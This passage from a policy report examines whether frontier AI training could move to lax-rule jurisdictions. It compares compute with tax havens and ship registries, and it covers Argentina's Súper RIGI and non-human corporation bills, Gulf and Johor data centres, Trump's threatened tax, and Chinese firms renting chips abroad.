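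In 2022 the 54-country African Group, led by Nigeria, proposed moving negotiations to the United Nations, where every country has a vote. Bajpai explains that tax losses matter so much to these countries because lower-income countries lose an estimated $47 billion a year to tax abuse by companies and individuals, equivalent to 49% of their public health budgets. Rich countries lose $433 billion, but that equals only 9% of their public health budgets. By Bajpai's count, eight countries voted against the terms of reference for the talks: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

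Countries are negotiating a UN framework convention on tax and two protocols, one on taxing services sold across borders and the other on tax disputes. Formal drafts of all three were ready by September 2026, according to *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) by Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups. The sixth of nine planned negotiating sessions opened in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. The final texts are due to go to the General Assembly in September 2027.

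*Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, estimates that governments could gain $394 billion in revenue from reform. That depends on countries joining, and the United States has said it will reject the outcome. A convention passed by majority vote without the countries where most multinationals are based might never come into force, like the 1986 convention on ship registration.

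The protocol on services has better prospects than the ship convention did, because a country can tax its own residents' payments to foreign companies without help from those companies' home states. Existing tax treaties often forbid this if the foreign company has no office in the country. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments therefore want the convention to require its members to renegotiate those treaties. This requirement would not bind the United States if it stayed out of the convention, and governments that taxed American technology companies anyway would risk the kind of retaliation that won the exemption.

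## Is AI computing as easy to move as money or a ship's registration?

The data centres that train frontier models cost tens of billions of dollars and can use more electricity than a large city. A developer can't move one as easily as a rich person moves a deposit or a shipowner changes flags. But a finished model is a file, which a developer can copy to another continent in less than an hour.

### A deposit, a flag and a training cluster

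A training cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one model. The table compares moving a cluster with moving money or changing a ship's flag.

| | Bank deposit | Ship's registration | Frontier training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | Usually under $100 | Thousands of dollars in fees | Tens of billions of dollars for a new site |
| Time | Minutes to days | Days | Eight months for one very fast project, usually two to three years |
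| Physical presence needed | None | None in the flag state, but the ship must visit ports | Land, buildings, power, cooling and staff |
| Visibility from outside | Low, unless banks report the account | High, since anyone can look up a ship and track it | High for the site, low for the work inside |
| Suppliers | Thousands of banks | Dozens of open registries | One company makes almost all the leading chips |
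| What others can seize or cut off | The account, or the bank's access to dollars | The ship, when it is in port | The site, its power, new chips and technical support |

The chips are the most expensive part of a cluster, and an owner could in principle move them. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sells them in racks of 72 that weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, so 100,000 chips would fill roughly twenty large cargo planes. But the owner couldn't use the chips until a site with enough power and cooling was ready, and building one takes far longer than flying the chips there.

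Outsiders can watch these sites being built. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large AI data centres using satellite images and building permits, and often estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. But a site training a forbidden model looks the same from above as one answering customers' questions. A bank deposit is harder to find, but once a bank reports it, the tax office has nearly all the information it needs.

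### What a frontier data centre costs

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre that Epoch tracks is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 that Epoch says the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch warns that about a fifth of its power estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

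Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's cost at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when the site had 946 megawatts. At that rate, about $38 million per megawatt, the site at its present size would have cost about $47 billion. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, the first 110,000 processors were probably running by October, and the site reached 946 megawatts in June 2026. The company sped up the project partly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

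According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A country that spent two years matching today's largest site would therefore have one about half the size of the largest by then.

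Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% everywhere else. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### What decides where companies build

Low taxes are the main attraction of a tax haven, but for a data centre they matter less than starting quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. It puts the data centre's lifetime value in the United States at about $10 billion and estimates how much of that value various setbacks would destroy.

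| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax breaks disappear | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a new site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month. Capital costs are high everywhere but vary little between countries, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the initial cost and are priced similarly around the world. If land and construction were a quarter cheaper in one country, the whole project would be only about 5% cheaper. India has low construction costs but ranks behind the United States because building takes longer in India.

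The paper estimates that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The Emirates' speed helps make a site there about 3.5% more valuable than an American one. These estimates leave out the war with Iran, in which two Amazon data centres in the Emirates were hit in March 2026. If the war delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates would fall from first place to sixth. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may target data centres to harm a rival.

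Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. They had few comparable projects to study outside the United States, and 100 megawatts is now too small for frontier training. They used a cost of capital of about 6%, based on what large technology companies pay, which probably understates what investors would demand in a risky country. A large enough tax break can still matter. They estimate that India's twenty-year tax holiday could save an eligible site more than $500 million, almost as much as a year's delay costs.

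The model's figures can be used to judge whether a developer would move to avoid safety rules, although the model doesn't include such rules. If a safety review at home kept a new 100-megawatt site idle for three months, the developer would lose about $178 million. Building in a country with lax rules, where construction took a year longer, would cost about $550 million, so waiting for the review would be cheaper. A developer would have more reason to leave if the rules banned its project, or if the other country already had a suitable data centre with spare capacity.

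Revenue from customers matters more than any of this. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, well over twice the Emirates' advantage. A haven would therefore find it hard to compensate customers with cheap power or low taxes if using it lost them even a small part of their sales in large markets.

### Who controls a data centre abroad

The government of the host territory has the most direct power over a data centre because it grants the permits, can send inspectors, and can order the electricity company to disconnect the site. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied which countries have this power over AI. In October 2023, they found that six large American and Chinese cloud companies together rented out AI chips from sites in 30 countries.

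They called 15 of these countries, along with the United States and China, the "Compute North", because these countries had chips powerful enough for training. Their governments could require an audit before a developer trained a model on their territory. Another 13 countries formed the "Compute South", with older chips better suited to running finished models. These countries could control which models ran locally but had less influence over how developers made them. The rest of the world was a "Compute Desert", with no AI chips for rent from these companies.

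The census counted locations rather than chips and left out private clusters, so it is a rough guide to capacity. It also became outdated quickly. The Emirates were in the Compute Desert in 2023 and first in Carnegie's ranking less than three years later, so a rich country can apparently change category in less time than most governments need to negotiate a treaty.

An AI compute haven would have this territorial power but decline to use it, so other governments would need another means of influence. The operator's home state has one, since it can give orders to its own companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* found that American companies operated only 18% of the 775 foreign data centre projects it reviewed, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. For projects meant for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of all investment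 and host-country companies for 11%. The remaining 36% had no named operator, partly because many projects were still being planned.

The study combined its 48% figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. It concluded that the American government might have a legal claim over about 76% of the total:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76.

For AI alone, Epoch's newer figures give a higher share. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, and American companies operate 56% of the 18% that is outside both the United States and China, then about 82% is either in the United States or operated by American companies in third countries. This estimate is rough because the study's data end in 2024 and measure investment rather than chips.

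A legal claim is also not enough to give a government control. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad, but it doesn't regulate how anyone trains a model, so applying safety rules abroad would probably take a new law. The host country might also forbid the company to obey. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar point about the whole supply chain. A government doesn't gain control just because its companies are linked to an activity or because the activity takes place on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine of the activities in the report, but only one of those takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four.

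The third source of control is the supply of chips. In the review of 775 data centres, every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Governments can therefore restrict exports to a host they distrust, although smugglers still get some chips through. Epoch's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute.

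### Why a small host has less independence than a tax haven

The Cayman Islands could write their own trust law, and nobody could take it away from them. A country that hosts AI supplies land, electricity and permission, but foreigners usually supply the chips and the company that runs them. Many existing havens could not even supply enough electricity for the largest data centers. Grand Cayman's peak demand is about 130 megawatts, and the Colossus 2 data center could use more than nine times that much.

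The host gains some bargaining power once the data centre is built, because the operator can't take the building away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can more easily tax, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk money into its territory. It could even seize the site. In March 2022, after Western sanctions required foreign leasing companies to take back their planes, Russia let its airlines re-register the aircraft at home and keep flying them. More than 400 planes, worth about $10 billion, were at stake. Bermuda, where many of them were registered, could suspend their safety certificates but could not bring them back.

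Seized chips would lose their value sooner than seized planes. An airliner can fly for 25 years, while the Carnegie model assumes that a data centre replaces its chips every four years. The host would also need engineers to run the cluster and, if it wanted current models, a developer willing to supply them. A large state with its own AI companies might accept these drawbacks, but a small one would get a few years' use from the equipment and scare off other investors, much as Nauru's banks lost their access to dollars.

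### The parts that move like money

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can use many of these machines remotely. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers around the world could usually send their training work to American data centres without much loss of performance. Developers in America could send work to data centres abroad in the same way. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies already rent computing outside China, which American rules generally allow.

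Moving the data for a training run takes hours. Fifteen trillion words or word fragments, a typical amount of training text for a large model, take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 hours. The finished model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers, might take up one terabyte if there are a trillion of them. The same connection would carry them in about 13 minutes.

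Finding enough spare chips is harder than sending the data. At the prices in the Carnegie model, renting a gigawatt of new chips for three months would cost about $6 billion, and very few sites are that large. Most of those sites belong to big American companies that use much of the capacity themselves or have promised it to partners. A developer might find a few thousand chips abroad within a day, but securing a frontier cluster would probably take long negotiations with a company that has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the US government.

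A company can also move its legal home by setting up a new foreign parent company to own it. This takes lawyers a few months and needn't involve moving any staff, which makes it the closest equivalent to changing a ship's flag. Home states can refuse to recognise the change. Under a 2004 American law, a company that moves under a foreign parent is still American for tax purposes if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent. A safety law could use a similar test, or apply to any company with staff or customers in the country.

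Model weights, software and training data resemble money because they are easy to copy and the copying is hard to detect. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose is also easy to move, because it takes far less computing than the original training. Frontier training resembles a factory, since it needs one very large site, or a few closely linked ones, for months. The factory comparison may weaken because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing.

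Running a popular model falls between the two. Each request is separate, so a company can spread the work over many ordinary data centres in different countries and shift it if one closes. A haven would attract this business more easily than frontier training, but it would have more competitors.

### HavenCo

In June 2000, a group of American programmers tried to sell internet businesses a way to escape the law. Their company, HavenCo, rented out space for computers on Sealand, a gun platform that Britain had built in the North Sea during the Second World War. Roy Bates had occupied the platform in 1966 and declared it an independent principality the next year, though no country recognises it. Sealand is about seven nautical miles from the English coast, so it was outside British waters until 1987, when Britain extended its territorial sea from three nautical miles to twelve.

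HavenCo promised to keep customers' data beyond the reach of foreign courts and banned little except child pornography, spam and hacking. It attracted only a handful of customers, mostly online casinos, which could already get licences and faster servers in established jurisdictions such as Antigua. Its platform ran on diesel generators, and fuel and staff came by boat. Companies on shore carried its internet traffic, so Britain could have shut the business down without sending anybody aboard.

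In the end Britain didn't need to. Ryan Lackey, the founder who had lived on the platform, fell out with the Bates family and left in 2002. The family took over the business, and its website disappeared in 2008. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argues in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) that HavenCo, which had promised freedom from law, needed law itself. When the family took control, the founders had no independent court to enforce their agreement. The family was also reluctant to provoke larger countries, and turned down a plan to stream films from the platform.

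HavenCo is good evidence that a data haven needs reliable courts and infrastructure, as Dharmapala and Hines would have predicted. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a recognised country with a power grid and undersea cables made a similar offer, because investors could believe such a country's promises. But an AI compute haven would depend on outsiders for far more equipment than HavenCo, which needed only a small room of computers.

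### Data centres at sea and in orbit

A floating data centre might work outside every country's territory, as ships do on the high seas. In October 2023, just after President Biden signed an order requiring developers to report large training runs, Del Complex, an art project presented as a company, advertised AI barges in international waters. Real companies are now working on data centres at sea, but they are doing so to find power. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Panthalassa has raised $250 million for wave-powered floating data centres in the Pacific.

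Under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over structures that others install for economic purposes within 200 nautical miles of its shore. Farther out, a data centre that counted as a ship would be mainly under its flag state's jurisdiction. The law is less clear about a buoy or platform that isn't a ship.

Floating data centres are the closest AI computing comes to a real flag of convenience, but a foreign flag would remove only one layer of control. Panthalassa is an American company, so the United States could regulate it wherever its machines floated. The machines also need chips, repairs and a connection to customers. A satellite link can carry short answers, but chips training a model together exchange far more data than it could handle. Floating data centres are therefore much better suited to running models than to training them.

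Orbital projects are more ambitious and mostly at an early stage. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip in November 2025. Google said that month that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of radio and satellites, for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

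A satellite's owner has less choice of flag than a shipowner. Under United Nations treaties, only a "launching state" can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The registering state keeps jurisdiction over the satellite. A haven might try to qualify by having a local company buy the launch, but the haven would then be liable for any damage the satellite caused on the ground, even if nobody had been careless, which is a much bigger risk than Liberia takes when it registers a tanker.

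The company's home government can also intervene. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission. The FCC made the company pay $900,000, even though the launch took place abroad. Satellite operators also need permission to use radio frequencies in the countries they serve, so a government can deny them access to its market. And because SpaceX launches most of the world's satellites, a developer that moved its computing into orbit to escape American rules might well depend on an American company to launch it.

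## Which governments are offering lax rules to AI companies, and have developers moved?

Argentina's president offers AI companies freedom from regulation more openly than the leader of any other large country, but by November 2026 his offer had attracted little computing. The Gulf states and the Malaysian state of Johor have attracted far more by offering electricity, money and fast construction. Developers have often warned that safety rules would drive them abroad, yet no frontier developer has publicly moved its training for that reason. The clearest case of training moving abroad is that of Chinese companies, which moved it to get access to American chips.

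### Argentina's offer

Argentina's President Javier Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," according to ABC News. His government plans to leave AI unregulated, create a new kind of company that software can run, and offer low taxes for large projects. The new company type and the low taxes are in bills before Argentina's Congress, but the plan to leave AI unregulated is only a promise, and it won't bind whoever wins the 2027 presidential election.

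Argentina is very different from most tax havens, which are tiny and better governed than other countries. It has about 46 million people, high taxes and a long history of defaulting on its debts, most recently in 2020. But it can keep its special terms separate from the rest of its economy, as Switzerland and London did, because only very large projects in new industries would qualify. It also has the land and energy that a small island lacks.

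The tax bill is known as the Súper RIGI, after the RIGI, an existing scheme for large investments. DLA Piper's *Súper RIGI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists AI and data centres among the eligible industries. Projects must be worth at least $1 billion and would pay 15% tax on profits, compared with 25% under the existing scheme and a standard rate of 35%. They would also import equipment duty-free, including chips for data centres. The 15% rate matches the global minimum tax, and one clause withdraws the income tax breaks to the extent that they would send Argentine revenue to a foreign government.

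Low taxes may not make up for the risk of investing in Argentina. Suppose a $3 billion data centre makes $200 million of taxable profit a year. The owner would pay $20 million a year less tax in Argentina than in a country that taxes profits at 25%. But if investors wanted a return one percentage point higher because they feared another economic crisis, the project would have to earn an extra $30 million a year.

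The bill is therefore meant to reduce investors' risk as well as their tax. It would fix a project's tax, customs, social security and currency rules for 30 years. Investors could take disputes with the government to arbitration outside Argentina, before three non-Argentine arbitrators. The Cayman Islands offered customers similar reassurance because final appeals went to judges in London. But Argentina's record makes the promise less credible. In 2013 it settled five arbitration awards it had left unpaid for years, and the winners accepted less than they were owed.

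The bill's 30-year guarantees would not cover AI regulation, so a later government could pass a safety law and apply it to data centres that Milei had attracted. The closest the bill comes to giving developers legal protection from safety rules is its promise that a project can operate without interruption unless a court orders otherwise. A future regulator might therefore need a judge's approval before halting a dangerous training run.

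### The bill in Congress

The lower house approved the Súper RIGI on 24 June 2026 by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026). The Senate has been harder, because a majority there takes 37 votes and Milei's party held only 20 seats in June. By DLA Piper's count, three blocs that had voted with the government on recent laws held another 18, so the support of all three would give Milei just one vote more than he needs.

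In early September, four senators allied with the government refused to sign the committee report that would have sent the bill to a vote. They wanted more protection for Argentine industry, according to Perfil's *Aliados del Gobierno trabaron el dictamen del Súper RIGI y piden cambios* (2026). M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026) reports that the government agreed to guarantee local suppliers a minimum share of the work and to make large data centres provide their own electrical substations. Both changes would raise developers' costs, but neither concerns AI safety.

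The bill then missed the government's target of a vote on 10 September. On 30 November Milei put it on the agenda for a special session of Congress in December, according to Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). Balza's *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Senate had an amended version to consider. If the Senate passes it, the lower house must approve the changes, and has planned a session for 17 December.

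### Companies without people

The other bill would replace a 1972 company law and create the "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots could run such a company, which could sign contracts and own property without human shareholders. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, presented the bill to a Senate committee in June. "Will this work? We don't know," he said, but he thought it worth trying.

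The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that even the most autonomous type of company under the plan would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and the company would also need a human compliance officer if money laundering rules applied.

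The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the plan would leave nobody clearly accountable for what a company did. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that a defined legal form would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named entity to deal with. He is right that a registered company is easier to find than an anonymous program. But a regulator or creditor also needs somebody who can pay for the harm or stop it, and a promoter with few assets may be unable to do either once the software is making its own decisions.

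Of Milei's proposals, this bill is the most like what older havens sell. The non-human corporation, like the British Virgin Islands' international business company, is a legal form that foreigners could use from abroad. The bill would therefore have almost no effect on where frontier training happens, because a company registered in Buenos Aires and run by software could rent all its computing in Texas.

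### What Argentina has attracted

Several technology companies have shown interest in Argentina. Visitor logs obtained by the Associated Press show that the investor Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle met Milei or his aides in 2026. Crusoe, which helped build OpenAI's main campus in Texas, sought talks with Argentine energy officials. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with an Argentine company, Sur Energy, for a data centre project in Patagonia worth up to $25 billion, though the letter doesn't oblige either company to build it.

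Firm commitments are much scarcer. Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia that it would lease to large technology firms for AI, but it had no customer in November 2026. Pampa Energía, one of Argentina's biggest power companies, was offering gas-fired electricity for a data centre near the Vaca Muerta shale field and was still looking for a developer. ABC News judges that Argentina lags behind its neighbours in competing to become South America's data centre hub.

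Even if Green Capital finds a customer, its site would be small by frontier standards. Colossus 2 has more than 1,200 megawatts. At its cost per megawatt, $3 billion would buy about 80 megawatts, including chips. If the customer paid for the computing equipment, which makes up about 80% of the cost, the same money might cover nearly 400 megawatts.

Argentina's earlier investment scheme is another reason to be cautious about announcements. DLA Piper reports that the government had approved 16 projects worth about $30 billion by May 2026, but the scheme had brought in only a net $762 million in foreign currency by the end of March, about 2.5% of the approved total. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the projects are mines and gas terminals that take years to build.

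The companies considering Argentina also have reasons unrelated to AI rules. Patagonia is cool, windy and nearly empty, and Vaca Muerta could fuel power stations. Marta Zlotkowska, Green Capital's head of international development, compared Patagonia with densely populated parts of the United States and Europe, where people are fighting over grid electricity. The main rules a builder could escape there would be those on power, land and noise.

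### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Johor

The Gulf has done much better. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) values the region's planned data centres at $153 billion. In May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The Emirates can offer gas, solar and nuclear power, money from state funds and quick construction.

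Lax safety rules were not part of this bargain. Neither the Emirates nor the United States at the federal level had a binding law on frontier AI safety at the time, so OpenAI had few such rules to escape. The Emirates accepted extra restrictions to get American chips. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments to satisfy the American government. Under the 2025 agreement, the Emirates promised stronger safeguards against chip diversion, and the American government has approved exports in batches.

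Saudi Arabia has followed a similar strategy through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In April 2025 the country's communications regulator also published a draft Global AI Hub Law, based on the idea of a "data embassy". Estonia created the first data embassy under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, where it keeps backup copies of important government databases in a data centre with legal protections like those of an embassy.

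The Saudi draft would extend the idea to businesses through three kinds of hub. A foreign government could run a data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use and under its own law. A company could run one under the law of a foreign country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A Saudi provider could also host customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi authorities had approved, and that country's courts could issue binding orders about the data.

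This would be the reverse of a flag of convenience if customers remained under their own country's law. A German company could use Saudi electricity while German courts kept their power over its data. The third kind of hub might be open to abuse, because a company could pick an approved country with weak rules, much as a Greek shipowner picks Liberia. But the draft mainly deals with who can demand or control data, and it doesn't promise developers freedom from safety rules on training.

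Johor's data centre growth began after neighbouring Singapore restricted new ones. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and set strict limits when it resumed approvals in 2022. Johor is just across a narrow strait and has more land and cheaper power. Its data centre capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by 2025. Malaysia's electricity company created a fast track that cut the wait for a connection from up to three years to about one, and the government offered tax breaks.

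Johor is therefore an example of displacement, but Singapore's restrictions concerned electricity, not AI safety. Johor has since become stricter too. By late 2024 it had rejected almost 30% of data centre applications, and in 2025 it stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water. A government that earns money from data centres has to manage their use of local resources, a problem it would not have if it only registered companies or ships.

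| Host | Power and land | Money | Speed or legal protection | Lax AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Wind, shale gas and empty, cool land | 15% tax and duty-free imports, if the bill passes | Fixed tax terms for 30 years and foreign arbitration | Promised by the president |
| United Arab Emirates | Gas, solar and nuclear power | Investment by state funds | Fast construction | Not part of the offer |
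| Saudi Arabia | Gas and solar power | Investment by the sovereign wealth fund | Foreign law for hosted data, in a draft law | Not part of the offer |
| Johor | Land and grid power next to Singapore | Tax breaks | Fast electricity connections | Not part of the offer |

### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American technology companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He gave no details of how it would work and said he hadn't yet told his officials, according to the Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) quotes him as saying first that he wouldn't allow companies to build abroad, and then that "they can" but would have to pay.

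Trump's reason was competition with China, which he said would otherwise "take all of them". His only example was a company that wanted to build in Finland. He didn't name it, but *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) notes that Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in four data centre sites there. A White House summary of the news conference repeated the remarks, but none of the releases published that day set out a policy.

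The threatened tax may never take effect. Under the American constitution only Congress can create a new tax, so Trump would need either a new law or some existing power, such as control over chip exports. The tax would also conflict with his support for the Abu Dhabi campus. But it wouldn't have to be very large to matter, because in the Carnegie Endowment's model the Emirates' advantage over the United States is only about 3.5% of a site's value.

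The Gulf press was divided about the effect. MEED called the threat a policy risk to the region's planned projects. Essaid (2026) suggested in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty about American policy and turmoil at Nvidia might give Gulf technology companies an edge. Both could be right, because a tax on American companies that build abroad might discourage Microsoft from building its own data centre in the Emirates, but it might not apply to a site that G42 built and an American company rented. Gulf companies would still need American permission to buy the chips.

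Trump acted to keep jobs and computing in the United States, and he has generally opposed strict AI regulation. A developer could therefore face pressure from its home government to stay even if that government had no safety rules. In the same week, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which would remove one practical reason to go abroad.

### Threats to leave

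Companies have warned for years that AI rules would drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's planned AI law. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. In June more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that innovative companies could move abroad.

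OpenAI used the argument again in August 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. The governor vetoed the bill, then signed a weaker safety law a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

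*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the case for giving up safety rules to stay competitive, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", by arguing that a lead in AI rarely lasts. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that abandoned its rules would take on a lasting risk for a brief advantage. The paper also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. That is plausible for some rules, but companies have worked hard to oppose rules that were quite clear.

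A developer's threat to leave can sway a government even if the government doubts it. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a safety law will drive away a developer worth $5 billion to the local economy, the expected loss is $500 million, which may outweigh the benefits the government sees in the law. The developer knows its own plans much better than the government does, and it risks little by exaggerating the threat.

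Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain why companies don't simply go wherever the rules are weakest. Playing governments against each other can win a company lighter rules in one place but leave it with different rules in every market. A developer that sells one model worldwide would usually rather meet a single standard than adapt the model for twenty countries. So companies often try to shape the rules of large markets, and sometimes support international standards they can accept. Governments also act strategically, because each wants rules that favour its own industry.

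### Products withheld from Europe

Some companies have acted on their complaints by delaying or withholding products in the European Union. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but waited until July to release it in the EU, after talks with the Irish privacy regulator. Apple released its AI features on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU the following March, and blamed the delay on European competition law. Beginning in September 2024, Meta's licences for some Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU.

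These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition and had little to do with the dangers of frontier AI. Most of the delays were also short. More importantly, the three companies withheld products without moving their computing. They had developed their models largely in the United States and continued to do so. The EU's AI law applies to models offered in Europe wherever they were trained, so using a data centre in Patagonia would not have exempted them.

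The location of training can matter more under other laws. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in Britain for using its pictures to train an image generator. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it had happened in Britain. Stability AI had rented computers in the United States, probably for the chips, but this still put the training outside British copyright law. A safety law that covered only training on a country's own territory would have the same weakness.

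### Chinese companies and chips abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. For most of that time, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were among those training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

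In a smaller case reported by the Wall Street Journal, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 4.8 petabytes of images, video and other training data, which would have taken about 44 days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips through a Malaysian company it had set up with local directors and an offshore parent. The engineers planned to take the finished model's parameters home.

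This is regulatory arbitrage, and it combined the methods of older havens with physically moving data to a foreign site. But the rule these companies were avoiding restricted who could have chips and set no safety conditions on training. Malaysia was useful because the United States would sell chips there, not because Malaysia had declined to regulate AI. In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. On 16 November 2026, according to the Associated Press, the Trump administration issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, to make it harder for China to train its best models on them.

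The episode also shows how quickly companies can move training when somebody else has already built the data centre. Instead of waiting two years for a new site, they used spare capacity in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners wanted customers. But 300 servers would hold roughly 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server, far fewer than a frontier training run now uses.

### Have safety rules decided where training happens?

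So far developers haven't moved. Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, where developers found capital, chip supplies, cloud companies and, until recently, fairly easy access to power. The big projects elsewhere have gone to places that offer some of the same things. Google chose Finland, which has a cool climate and nuclear and wind power, for a €13 billion investment, even though the EU has one of the world's strictest AI laws. In May 2025 an Emirati state-backed fund, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral announced a campus near Paris that could reach 1.4 gigawatts.

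This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers have had little regulation to escape by moving to a country like Milei's Argentina. Governments have mostly asked them to publish safety plans, test their models and report serious incidents. These duties cost far less than a year's delay in opening a data centre, and many apply wherever the training happens. No large economy has made a developer get permission before a frontier training run, so nobody has seen how developers would respond if a regulator refused.

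Companies have moved when a rule came close to banning what they wanted to do and a nearby country had land, power or chips available. Singapore's pause on new data centres helped create Johor's data-centre industry, and American export controls led Chinese companies to train models in Southeast Asia. A strict enough safety rule could have a similar effect, although suitable sites for frontier training are much scarcer.

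One such rule may now be a little more likely. At the news conference where he threatened the tax, Trump also said that he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, though he gave no details. Together, the two countries have more than 80% of the world's AI computing power. If they set binding limits on training, Argentina's promise would be much more valuable to developers, and the United States and China would have much more reason to stop Argentina from keeping it.

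## How much harm does one uncovered jurisdiction do?

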